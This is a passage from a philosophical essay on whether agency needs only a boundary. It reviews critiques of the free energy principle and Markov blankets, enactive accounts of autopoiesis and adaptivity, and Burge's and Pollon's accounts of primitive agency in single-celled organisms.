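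The paper that makes the strongest claim for boundaries ends with a search for something besides a boundary. The circulating flow doesn't obviously provide it, since water in a whirlpool also circulates.

### Gaps in the proof

Friston calls his 2013 proof heuristic. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked it step by step in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and found that work on the principle uses two definitions of a Markov blanket. Under the definition in the proof, the inside and the outside don't affect each other directly. Later papers use a statistical definition, conditional independence, which the first definition doesn't guarantee.

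The earlier example of the room and the wall ignored delays. Suppose the cold still gets in only through the wall, but the wall and the room both take hours to cool. If the wall is at 5 degrees and the street is at freezing point, the wall is probably still cooling, so it was warmer an hour ago and the room will be warmer than if the wall had been at 5 degrees all day. We can therefore learn something about the room from a thermometer in the street even after reading the one on the wall.

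Biehl and colleagues give an example with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, and no direct influence between inside and outside. Their figures imply a correlation between inside and outside of 0.44, which falls to 0.15 once the blanket is fixed. Mutual information falls from about 0.155 bits to about 0.017 bits, so the blanket removes most of the dependence between inside and outside, but not all of it. They also construct the opposite case, in which the inside and outside influence each other directly but the effects cancel out, so the system still satisfies the statistical definition.

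The proof has problems even when a system satisfies both definitions. Friston argues that the free energy can describe the flow only if the divergence between belief and reality doesn't change as the internal and active states change. From this he concludes that the divergence is at its minimum, and therefore zero, but a constant divergence need not be at its minimum. Biehl and colleagues describe a system in which the divergence is constant and can be arbitrarily large, so the supposed beliefs can be arbitrarily wrong. They also show that, for some systems, no way of assigning beliefs to internal states makes the free energy describe the flow.

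The lemma can be made true by letting the belief depend on the blanket as well as on the internal states, since one can then define the belief as the correct probability distribution. But this makes the lemma trivial, because the belief is then correct whatever the internal states do.

*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) continues Friston's side of the exchange. By then, newer versions of the theory attributed the belief to the *most likely* internal state, given the state of the blanket, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version, but they regard it as a different theory. When the wall is cold, the most likely state of the room is cold, and this encodes the belief that the street is probably cold. On one day in ten, the room behind the cold wall is warm, but the theory still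 attributes the same belief to it.

The belief therefore depends only on the blanket. As Biehl and colleagues point out, if the blanket is exact, the internal states are no better than the blanket for predicting the outside. This matters for the claim that having a boundary is enough to have an interior. On the newer version, having a boundary is enough only to provide a way of describing that boundary, and the description would be the same however far the actual interior departed from its most likely state.

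### How common are blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examine how often a system meets the conditions the theory requires. They study the simplest systems that could meet them, those with only weak, linear influences. They argue that if the conditions seldom hold there, they are unlikely to hold in more complex biological systems.

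Let $C_{\lambda s}$ be the strength with which the sensory state influences the internal state, and similarly for the other pairs. With one variable of each kind and noise of strength $\varsigma^2$, the statistical link that remains between inside and outside once the blanket is fixed is approximately

$$H_{\psi\lambda} \approx -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{\psi s}\,C_{\lambda s} + C_{\psi a}\,C_{\lambda a}\right)$$

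An exact blanket requires this to be zero. The first product is zero unless the sensory state influences both sides, as when the doorbell can be heard both in the room and in the street. The second is zero unless the active state influences both sides, as when the lamp also shines into the room. If either happens, the blanket is exact only if the two products cancel, which requires the strengths of the influences to match by coincidence. Stronger influences add further terms, which must also be zero.

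Exact blankets are rare even in simple systems, but good approximations are common where influences are weak. If all four strengths are 0.1 and the noise has strength 1, the formula gives a leftover link of 0.005, or about 0.00002 bits. In Biehl and colleagues' example, the strengths are two-thirds and the leftover link is nearly a thousand times larger in bits. A good approximation may be enough for someone who only wants to say that a cell has a boundary.

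But deriving beliefs also requires that no circulating flow links the external, sensory, active and internal states. Aguilera and colleagues find this condition much harder to meet. In weakly coupled systems, it means that active states can't directly influence the outside and sensory states can't directly influence the inside, so the lamp wouldn't light the street and nobody in the room would hear the bell. The remaining influences would have to be equally strong in both directions, and the four kinds of states would form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. Biehl and colleagues arrive at the same chain by another route and doubt whether "sensory" and "active" still mean anything in it.

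Aguilera and colleagues note, however, that organisms depend on influences that are stronger in one direction than the other. These let organisms regulate their exchanges with the environment and keep their inside different from the outside. A later version of the theory permits some circulation between groups of states, but Aguilera and colleagues can't see how it connects to minimising free energy.

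The theory also uses averages to draw conclusions about individual behaviour. It gives the average direction in which a system moves whenever its blanket is in a certain state. Suppose someone has a hand on her front door, and half the time she is going out and half the time she is coming in. Her average movement is zero, even though she is moving in or out each time. To know which way she is going, we need to know where she was a moment ago.

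Aguilera and colleagues simulated this kind of average alongside the true course of the most likely external state. The two soon diverged, even with very little noise and an agent that only observed its surroundings. In weakly coupled systems, the approximation is valid only if there is no noise and the agent has no effect on the outside. This restriction is a problem for a theory of agency, because agents act on their surroundings. Friston and his collaborators had by then said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply that this may be true but uninformative. Organisms in a population may on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, but knowing this hardly helps us predict what one organism will do next.

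They also show that a mapping between the most likely internal and external states doesn't require a Markov blanket. In a linear system, almost any variable that correlates with both can provide this mapping. If so, the boundary isn't why the inside appears to track the outside.

In their published comment *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agree that Aguilera and colleagues have found an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the movement of the most likely state. They credit the critique with improving understanding of the theory, but argue that it misinterprets the relation between surprise and free energy, especially where the two reach their minima. Neither the ambiguity nor the alleged misinterpretation affects how common exact blankets are.

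### Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

The 2022 version of the theory by Friston and colleagues avoids some of these problems by describing whole *paths*, the courses that states take over time, instead of states at a single moment. This solves the problem of the slow-cooling wall, because once we have the complete record of the wall's temperature, the record from the street adds no information about the room. A blanket does follow as long as the inside and the outside don't directly influence each other and the noise in each is independent. The theory also no longer assumes that the system has settled into a steady state.

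Friston and colleagues use the word *particle* for the internal states together with their blanket, whatever its size. They can read the internal states as beliefs only if each path of the blanket corresponds to a different most likely path of the internal states. They argue that many systems meet this condition, but they don't prove that all do. They also say that we can never observe the internal states directly, so we can only say that the inside looks as if it infers the outside. Within these limits, they distinguish several kinds of particle.

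| Kind of particle | What it requires | How the theory describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | No active states | It may infer the outside, but nobody outside could tell |
| Active | At least some active states | What it infers can show in what it does |
| Conservative | Active, with almost no random noise in its own states | It looks as if it has a purpose |
| Strange | Conservative, and its active states don't directly influence its internal states | It looks as if it also infers its own actions |

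Friston and colleagues think the first distinction keeps the theory from attributing minds to everything. If a particle is inert, meaning it has no active states, its inside can't affect anything outside, so no observation could establish whether it infers anything. They give the interior of a black hole as an example. This limits what one can claim about inert particles, but it doesn't show that they are different on the inside, since the same equations describe inference in them too.

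For conservative particles, the most likely path minimises the *expected free energy*. If $\alpha$ is the joint path of the active and internal states, and $s$ and $\psi$ now stand for whole paths, this is

$$E(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\psi \mid s,\alpha)\,\big\|\,p(\psi \mid \alpha)\,\big]\Big]$$

Both averages run over what the particle is likely to sense if it follows $\alpha$. The first term is the expected cost, which is high if $\alpha$ is likely to lead to sensations that are unusual for the particle. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the sensations would change an estimate of what is going on outside the particle. A particle that minimises $E$ looks as though it seeks the sensations it prefers and tries to learn about its surroundings.

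A particle "prefers" certain sensations only in the sense that they are typical of it. In this sense, a marble in a bowl prefers the bottom. The class of conservative particles may also be very wide, because random noise averages out in large objects. Friston and colleagues remark that one could argue that all macroscopic particles are conservative. If looking purposeful in this way were enough for agency, agents would be extremely common.

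Friston and colleagues speak of agency only in strange particles, whose active states influence their internal states only through effects on the senses. In other active particles, this influence can be direct. Suppose that people in the room can flick the switch of the outside lamp but can't see whether it is lit. They can infer that the lamp is probably on if more visitors start ringing the bell. The internal states of a strange particle encode beliefs of this sort about its active states as well as about the outside, which is why Friston and colleagues speak of apparent autonomy or agency.

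Friston and colleagues illustrate an odd consequence of this with a fish. An observer sees the fish searching for food, but in the fish's own model, the water carries it along and delivers food to its mouth. The fish needn't know that it is moving itself. They suggest that recognising oneself as the author of one's actions requires a further kind of particle, with a deeper model that includes beliefs about how certain its other beliefs are.

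Two simulations illustrate active inference. In one, a simulated agent moves its arm to produce something like handwriting. Six internal states become active in turn, each linked to a location that attracts the finger, and the arm moves to fulfil the resulting predictions about what the agent will feel and see. One of the internal states responds to downward strokes but not upward ones. It also responds, after a slight delay, when the agent only watches the same movement. In the other simulation, an agent looks at a picture of a face, which might be upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to the spot it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and grows more confident about which face it is seeing.

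In the 2013 soup simulation, Friston started with simple interactions and looked for signs of inference in the result. In these later simulations, the inference is built into the equations. They show that a system with such beliefs could write or explore a picture, but not that such a system will form wherever there is a lasting boundary.

Friston's position has therefore moved a long way towards requiring more than a boundary. In 2013, a blanket and a steady state were enough for something to appear to perceive, act and preserve itself. By 2022, apparent agency also required active states, very little noise, and internal states that the system's actions can affect only through its senses. A rock could fail the first of these conditions even if it has a blanket. The new conditions concern how the system's parts influence each other, so someone who thinks a boundary is enough could say that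 they only specify the right kind of boundary. But the last condition is about what reaches the internal states, which matters only because those states are supposed to encode something.

Even this is probably not enough. Consider a thermostat that adjusts its heater in exact proportion to the temperature it reads. The heater affects the control unit only by warming the air around the sensor, so the active state has no direct influence on the internal state. The control unit's state follows the reading exactly, so different readings correspond to different internal states. If the noise is small enough, the thermostat seems to qualify as a strange particle. It could be described as inferring from the warmth of the air that its heater is on. Kirchhoff and colleagues try to exclude simple cases by distinguishing mere from adaptive active inference, but the thermostat's main difference from a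 bacterium may be that its target is one we chose, and it is no worse off if the room freezes.

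## The case that self-production and norms are needed too

On the *enactive* view, a thermostat isn't an agent, because people built it and chose its target. Enactivists hold that an agent has to make and maintain its own boundary and interior. They also hold that its *norms*, the standards by which things go well or badly for it, have to come from this activity rather than from a designer or observer.

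### Cells and crystals

The view grew out of the work of two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term *autopoiesis* (from the Greek for "self-producing") in the early 1970s. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that build up and break down components. These components must both continuously regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

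A bacterium's enzymes drive the reactions that produce the molecules of its membrane, along with more enzymes. The membrane holds the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and the reactions stop. The membrane also falls apart if the reactions stop first, because nothing replaces the molecules it loses.

A crystal growing in a sugar solution resembles a cell in some ways. It has a definite surface, which helps extend the crystal because dissolved molecules attach to it in a regular pattern. If someone chips off a corner, the crystal may even grow it back. But the crystal only arranges sugar molecules that were already in the solution and doesn't make any itself. It also doesn't need to keep growing to exist. It keeps its shape if we take it out and dry it, whereas a cell that stops producing its parts disintegrates.

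Varela describes a simple simulation of the process, which he, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974. Particles of a raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a two-dimensional grid. When a catalyst meets raw material, it produces a building block. These blocks can link into chains, and they eventually decay. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. Raw material passes through the loop easily, but building blocks rarely do, and the catalyst cannot leave. Production therefore continues inside, and spare building blocks accumulate. When a link in the loop decays, a spare block can drift into the gap and close it.

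Autopoiesis is a stricter requirement than a self-maintained boundary, which only has to last because of what the system does. An autopoietic system must also make the parts that maintain its boundary. Varela thinks chemists have come close to this with reverse micelles, tiny water droplets enclosed by soap-like molecules. A reaction inside the droplet produces more of these molecules.

### How a perspective arises

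Varela argues that self-production explains both the boundary and the internal perspective. By making itself a unit, an organism also determines what lies outside it and which parts of the outside make a difference to it.

Varela's example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar gradient, the viscosity of the water and the beating of the flagellum without mentioning food. The sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it in a way that keeps the bacterium going. Without the bacterium, the gradient would have the same chemical properties, but nothing in the dish would be food. Varela calls the surroundings as an observer would describe them the *environment*, and the surroundings as they bear on the organism its *world*. Rocks and crystals have an environment but no world, because no chemical difference in their surroundings matters more to them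 than any other.

What matters to an organism depends on what it lacks. Chemicals run short and membranes tear, and in Varela's account each breakdown triggers some action on whatever is missing. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium is always running out of it. Varela adds that this involves no purpose beyond the circular logic of autopoiesis, and no central part that decides what is relevant.

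An organism's world can be very different from its environment. To us, a bacterium following a trail of sugar is moving through space. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium only has access to a concentration that rises and falls over time as its flagella turn one way or the other, and can't register its own movement through space.

Varela describes a point of view, not just an internal model. But he moves quickly from "sugar keeps the bacterium going" to "sugar is meaningful for the bacterium". A chemist could confirm the first statement, which is about cause and effect. Someone who doubts that bacteria have a point of view can accept it and treat the second as a convenient way of saying the same thing.

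The German philosopher Helmuth Plessner had made a related distinction in *Levels of Organic Life and the Human* (1928). He thought that a lifeless body simply stops at its edge, so the edge of a stone belongs to the stone no more than to the surrounding air, but a living body's boundary belongs to the body, which both closes itself off and opens itself to its surroundings there. This resembles edbs's remark that cutting a rock only exposes more rock. A cell's membrane, by contrast, is a part of the cell and has a function.

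Self-production offers a way to break the symmetry of Markov blankets. If Plessner and Varela are right, the membrane belongs to the cell rather than to the pond around it, because the cell makes it.

### Better and worse

Autopoiesis is all or nothing. According to Varela, an autopoietic system stays intact through disturbances within a certain range and disappears when disturbances exceed that range. Di Paolo (2005) argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that autopoiesis isn't enough for a point of view, because it doesn't make one way of staying alive better or worse than another.

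Suppose a cell dies if the salt inside it rises above 10 units. Two such cells both contain 8 units, but the salt is rising by 1 unit a minute in one and falling at the same rate in the other. Both cells are currently producing themselves, so they are equally autopoietic, but the first will die in two minutes if the salt keeps rising. If nothing in the cells responds to this difference, a rising salt level is bad only from the point of view of an observer who can predict the cell's death.

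Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts on this before it reaches the limit. The doomed cell would be adaptive if it detected the rise in salt and started to pump salt out. A tougher cell that could survive 1,000 units of salt would be safer than either of the others, but it would not be adaptive if it didn't register the change.

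Varela's example of a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient can't show whether self-production is enough for a perspective, because the bacterium is also adaptive. The water droplets that make their own skin are a better test, because they come close to being autopoietic but don't behave differently depending on whether their situation is getting better or worse. If it seems strange to credit such a droplet with a point of view, Di Paolo was right that Varela's account needed something more.

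Adaptivity alone isn't enough either. A controller in a car engine can detect that the temperature is rising towards a limit and turn on a fan before it gets there. But the limit is there to protect the engine for the driver, and the controller does nothing to produce itself. For Di Paolo, an adaptive system must regulate the conditions of its own existence.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

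Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They started from the rough idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derived three conditions from this and argued that each is necessary and that the three together are sufficient.

*Individuality* requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because someone uses them together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't owe their identity to an observer in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to pick it out, and so on without end. But this shows only that some agents must distinguish themselves without help, and they need to show that all agents must.

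They also offer a test that doesn't mention observers. An individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The environment is everything outside the network that affects it and is affected by it. A bacterium needs sugar, for instance, but the sugar doesn't depend on the bacterium, so the sugar belongs to the environment.

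*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. This is difficult to define precisely. Requiring the system to supply the energy would rule out a gliding bird, since the wind supplies most of the energy for its flight. Measuring whether changes in the system statistically precede changes outside it hardly distinguishes diving off a cliff from falling off it, since gravity dominates almost all of both descents.

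Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent can change the conditions under which it and its environment interact. If $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of the environment, they write

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The first two equations are symmetrical: the system and its environment affect each other under a set of conditions $Q$. The last adds that, over some interval $T$, the system changes one of these conditions, $p$. For the diver, $p$ is her contact with the cliff, which she ends with a few muscle movements before falling. Someone who slips falls in the same way but didn't bring about the change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable, so the asymmetry partly depends on how the equations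 are written.

*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its interactions according to norms of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because they don't serve any goal or follow any norm of hers. It must also be possible to fail to meet a norm, as when a bacterium fails to find food. The law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to obey it. In the simplest organisms, the norms follow from individuality, because certain conditions are good for a network that would run down without them.

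Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several cases, including planetary systems and atomic nuclei. They deny that a force holding parts together is enough to make something an individual in their sense. They don't discuss rocks, but a rock would fail for the same reason. It moves when something pushes it, and a crack isn't a failure by any standard of the rock's own.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norms | Agent? |
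|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Protocell while water seeps through its membrane | Yes | No | Yes, if the seepage helps it | No |
| Protocell pumping ions across its membrane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A *protocell* is a minimal cell-like system with a metabolism and a membrane. When water seeps through the membrane, the protocell may benefit, but ordinary physics alone moves the water. When the protocell pumps ions against their natural direction of flow, it controls the exchange and helps to keep itself intact. So the same protocell can be an agent in one interaction and not in another. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency only with respect to a particular interaction between a system and its environment.

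This view differs from edbs's in more than strictness. The final definition separates the system from its environment by the pattern of dependence among processes, and doesn't mention a membrane or a Markov blanket. A surface in space is only one way to sustain such a pattern. Inside the system, Babcock and McShea looked for parts that direct other parts, while Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole system to regulate its interactions, without a central controller following a fixed rule. They concede that this leaves the status of reflexes unclear. When someone's hand jerks away from a hot stove, the movement protects her, but a local circuit produces it with little help from the rest of her body.

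### Pendulums and riverbanks

Some supporters of the free energy principle have tried to accommodate these ideas. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that a blanket isn't enough for autonomy and divide active inference into two kinds.

Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate *mere active inference* with Huygens's pendulums, which Friston had already compared to his soup. The beam the pendulums hang from serves as the blanket, because each pendulum can affect the other only by moving it, and clamping the beam ends the coupling. Each pendulum "infers" the other only in the sense that their states are correlated. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat a pendulum's position as its active state and its velocity as its sensory state, and admit that this stretches both terms.

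A pendulum can't change its relation to the world, however. Its next movement depends only on its present situation. An organism capable of *adaptive active inference* has a model that extends into the future, so it can compare the likely results of several actions and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. A pendulum with this ability would detach itself from its beam and look for other beams whose movements revealed more pendulums. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of an animal that can't swim and comes to a riverbank. It has to avoid the edge without first falling in to learn what happens, and it can do this if evolution has given it the expectation that animals like it don't end up in water.

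Kirchhoff and colleagues connect both halves of the enactive view to their own. They equate *sense-making*, the enactivists' term for treating events as good or bad, with adaptive active inference. They also treat the self-producing network as a system with a Markov blanket, and conclude that any system with a blanket will contain processes of autopoietic self-generation. Their own example contradicts this conclusion, because the pendulums have a blanket but don't produce or repair themselves.

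The proposed match with sense-making is also loose. A protocell pumping out ions meets the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but it may not compare possible futures. A machine could compare futures very well without producing any of its parts. Kirchhoff and colleagues have found a real difference between pendulums and animals, but it lies in planning rather than self-production.

### The electricity control centre

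The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects to the whole strategy in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022). She argues that the free energy principle treats being alive as keeping certain quantities stable despite disturbances, which a pendulum also does when it returns to rest after a push. If stability is all the principle describes, it can't explain why only some stable things produce themselves or actively work to continue existing. Its supporters must then either treat talk of goals as merely convenient or attribute goals to pendulums, which Nave calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

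Her main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, near Reading. It monitors millions of sensors to keep the grid at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, it brings in reserves, for instance by having a power station in Wales release water stored near a mountaintop. It also forecasts demand and bad weather so it can act in advance. The centre itself depends on keeping the grid running, because in a long blackout its backup generators would eventually run out and it would stop working.

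For Nave, the decisive difference is that the control centre survives a loss of power and a cell does not. When the current stops, the centre's wires and transistors stay intact, and it can carry on as before once the current returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and the metabolism they make possible has to keep replacing them, so without energy the cell's structure disintegrates for good. A cell therefore depends on its own activity to exist, and not only to keep working as the control centre does.

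Varela also describes autopoiesis in terms of stability, which creates a further difficulty for enactivists. He calls it the organisation that "maintains the very organization itself as an invariant", which could be taken to mean that a cell is a kind of thermostat whose controlled quantity is its own organisation. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought of organisms in roughly this way, as systems that keep essential variables within limits. Bich and Arnellos reject this interpretation of autopoiesis. A thermostat can work with stable parts that it did not produce, but they argue that the theory requires components that are intrinsically unstable and produced by the system.

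Nave doesn't think the usual enactive definition succeeds either, because a network of mutually dependent processes could also describe the water cycle, in which evaporation forms clouds, clouds produce rain, and rain refills the rivers and seas from which water evaporates. She prefers a definition by the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno that uses *constraints*. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as a membrane channels the flow of ions. In an organism, the constraints channel the processes that rebuild them. Mountain slopes channel rain into rivers, but the rain wears the slopes down instead of rebuilding them.

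A defender of the free energy principle could reply with a distinction that Kirchhoff and colleagues drew four years before Nave's thesis. The principle covers both pendulums and people, but only people select actions by their expected consequences. This distinction excludes the pendulum from agency but not the control centre, which acts on its forecasts. By that test, the control centre is a stronger candidate for agency than a protocell.

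Friston's simulated soup suggests a stronger reply. When he stopped the internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours, the whole structure collapsed. The free energy principle can therefore describe a system that, unlike a copper wire, depends on its own activity to exist. But although the arrangement of the soup's 128 subsystems is precarious, the subsystems themselves never decay, and none of them produces another. The soup maintains its own boundary without producing itself, and Nave insists on that distinction.

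The defender could also say that the principle was meant only to describe whatever persists, not to explain self-production, and that biologists can find out which persisting things make themselves. This division of labour is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that a lasting boundary is enough for agency, since the biologists would be identifying what separates agents from pendulums.

### Organisation first, blankets later

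*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, preprint, June 2026) works out such a division in detail. It treats Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools for use only after one has identified a system's organisation by other means.

López-Díaz and Gershenson begin with a diagram of which components produce, repair and assemble which others, and check whether the system itself makes everything that does the producing. Next, they assign each process a time lag. An enzyme may do its work quickly and need replacing only much later, and the system survives only if each replacement arrives before the old part stops working. Finally, they choose measurable variables to represent the components and describe how each variable's probabilities depend on the others. A Markov blanket belongs to this last stage because it is a property of a set of random variables. They stress that the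 diagram doesn't determine the probability model, which is only one acceptable way to represent the diagram.

On this account, finding a thing's Markov blanket doesn't show that it is an agent. We can describe a pendulum, a power grid, a candle and an organism with the same kind of statistics, but we can't tell from those statistics which of them makes its own parts.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also separate agency from *autonomy*. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up while taking in matter and energy from outside. It is an agent only if its internal organisation also lets it adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They think this anticipation can come from processes that run at different speeds, so that traces of the past influence what the system does next, without a separate part that makes predictions. Their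 account partly keeps Kirchhoff and colleagues' emphasis on the future but also requires self-production. The control centre would not meet that requirement because others build and repair it.

They are less fair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whom they group with Ashby as equating agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. They think this standard could also admit flames, hurricanes and thermostats. The 2009 definition clearly excludes thermostats, but a candle flame is a harder case. Its heat vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat, so it seems to be a network of processes that would each run down without the others. But the flame draws in air in much the same way whether or not it is about to go out. It doesn't detect a threat and change its behaviour in response, so it probably fails the asymmetry condition.

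### Agency or life?

The enactivist definition of agency may really be a definition of life. Varela presents autopoiesis as what distinguishes the living from the nonliving, and most of the examples that pass the later tests are cells or animals. If the definition picks out only organisms, it doesn't explain why something must be alive to act.

Barandiaran and colleagues answer that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They qualify the claim that it is sufficient by saying that a living thing is an agent when its conditions require it to regulate its interactions. Not everything that happens to a living thing is something it does. For example, a kitten is alive while its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.

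A self-sustaining network could also consist of patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits, rather than chemical reactions. A habit can keep itself going, because each repetition makes the next more likely, and it fades if nobody practises it. Norms could then arise from what keeps a habit or a way of life going rather than from what keeps a body alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise allow for synthetic agents that aren't alive, provided they regenerate themselves, have norms based on their own continuation, and anticipate what is coming.

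This answer broadens the definition, perhaps too much. Consider a smoker who is trying to quit. Her craving leads her to buy cigarettes, smoking relieves the craving for a while, and the relief strengthens the habit. The habit sustains itself partly by changing how she deals with her surroundings. If a self-sustaining habit can be an agent, we might have to count this one as an agent competing with the smoker. Barandiaran and colleagues do allow different autonomous organisations to overlap in the same material, but few people would describe her craving as the agent that buys the cigarettes.

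Some actions also don't help to maintain the one who performs them. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. The swimming is clearly an action, but it wears out the fish's body. Appealing to reproduction doesn't do much to answer this objection, because Varela regards reproduction as something added to the basic organisation of living things. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an action contribute to *some* of the processes that make up the agent, so they could point to the patterns of nervous activity that the swimming sustains, but almost any repeated movement would then meet their requirement.

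It is also doubtful that an agent must be at risk. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a system can act only if its identity is in jeopardy, though the threat can be as mild as a tension or imbalance. But if a woman became invulnerable overnight and no longer needed food, air or repair, she could still get up the next morning and write to her sister, and it would be very odd to say that she had stopped acting. An enactivist could reply that her friendships and habits still need upkeep, even if her body doesn't. But then her agency no longer depends on an unstable metabolism, and Nave's contrast between a cell and a control centre doesn't settle whether something with durable parts can act.

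## The case that one of the two can be missing

A woman who became invulnerable overnight would have no boundary to maintain, but she would still have a perspective, including thoughts about her sister. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, seems to lack a perspective, at least in the stronger senses. It finds food and backs away from obstacles, but it has no nervous system and perhaps no thoughts or feelings. If it is an agent, then agents don't need a perspective in those senses. Whether agents have to maintain themselves is a separate question, so one can drop either requirement and keep the other.

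### Acting without representing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory that explains action by the mental states and events that cause it, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to exhibit genuine agency. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) that a primitive kind of agency requires no beliefs, desires or intentions, and probably extends to amoebae and paramecia.

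Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, sets out the account from Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where most of the relevant passages match his earlier article word for word. Burge starts from examples rather than a definition. Eating, swimming, hunting, mating, navigating and caring for young all seem active by their nature. Paramecia, fish and people all swim, so he counts all three as acting.

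He then describes what the examples have in common. An action is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour, not just from one of its subsystems. A paramecium's eating is an action because it rotates its whole body so that its gullet faces the food. When proteins pass through its membrane, only a part of it is involved, so this isn't even behaviour. The same goes for muscle spasms and for the tiny jumps of the eyes as someone looks around.

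Things that a whole animal does passively fall between these. Examples are shivering, sneezing and a deer freezing in the headlights. They are useful, but Burge doesn't count them as actions, because they don't come from the animal's central capacities. A cough is usually passive too, but it is an action if someone does it to attract attention.

Barandiaran and colleagues count a protocell's pumping of ions as an action. But by Burge's test, it looks more like the transfer of proteins, which the membrane does while the rest of the cell stays as it is.

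In Burge's account, creatures acted long before any creature perceived, and perception grew out of what those early creatures needed and did. For him, to perceive is to represent something as being a certain way, which one can get right or wrong. He looks for this in *perceptual constancies*, such as our ability to see a door as the same rectangle while it swings open, even though its image on the retina keeps changing shape. Some insects and spiders have constancies of this kind. An amoeba's sensitivity to light doesn't qualify, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity* notes that perception in Burge's theory is a distinctively psychological kind.

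When a paramecium bumps into something, calcium flows into the cell, its cilia reverse and it backs away. The calcium briefly carries information about an obstacle outside, and the paramecium uses this information to get away, which is enough for an internal model. Burge can accept this and still deny that such states represent the obstacle, since nothing in the cell separates how the obstacle is from how it affects the cell.

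### What coordinates a single cell?

Pollon objects that Burge never explains what "central behavioral capacities" are in a single cell. In larger animals, Burge associates them with the central nervous system. A paramecium doesn't have one, and Pollon thinks its nucleus is no substitute. Control by the central nervous system is a poor test even for animals with brains, because the brain controls shivering and sneezing as well as swimming. Pollon concludes that on the most straightforward biological readings of the phrase, every behaviour counts as an action. Adjusting the reading to fit the examples brings back the mental representations that Burge wanted to do without.

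Burge says he is offering a rough guide based on examples, not a definition, so he could reply that biologists will fill in the details. Pollon answers that the account would then be compatible with anything biologists might find. This is a serious problem for Burge's theory but a smaller one for his examples. People knew that fish swim long before they knew how a fish's nerves coordinate its muscles, and we might know that a paramecium swims before we know what coordinates its movements.

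Pollon's own proposal does not require central capacities. He studied research on *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, and *Daphnia*, the water flea, and argues that they move towards the place that best balances their needs, which often compete. For instance, the brightest water might be too warm, so a creature that needs light does best somewhere dimmer and cooler. He calls this *utopic behaviour* and considers it the basic form of agency. Biologists can test for it without settling whether the creature represents anything. But the proposal ties agency to changing location, so it is hard to see how it covers a person doing sums at a desk.

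Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, takes a similar view of bacteria. He thinks they are too adaptive to be mere machines, but can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinking requires. He therefore calls them adaptive agents but not cognitive ones, and places both kinds of agency on one continuum.

### Agents as centres of subjectivity

The philosopher Helen Steward agrees with Burge that agency doesn't require beliefs, but she requires more of an agent than he does. *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), a reader's notes on her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, reports that she gives our mature concept of an agent roughly four features. An agent can move at least some parts of what we think of as its body. It is "a centre of some form of subjectivity". We can properly ascribe to it at least some simple mental states, such as trying, wanting or perceiving. And it *settles*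 certain matters about how its body moves.

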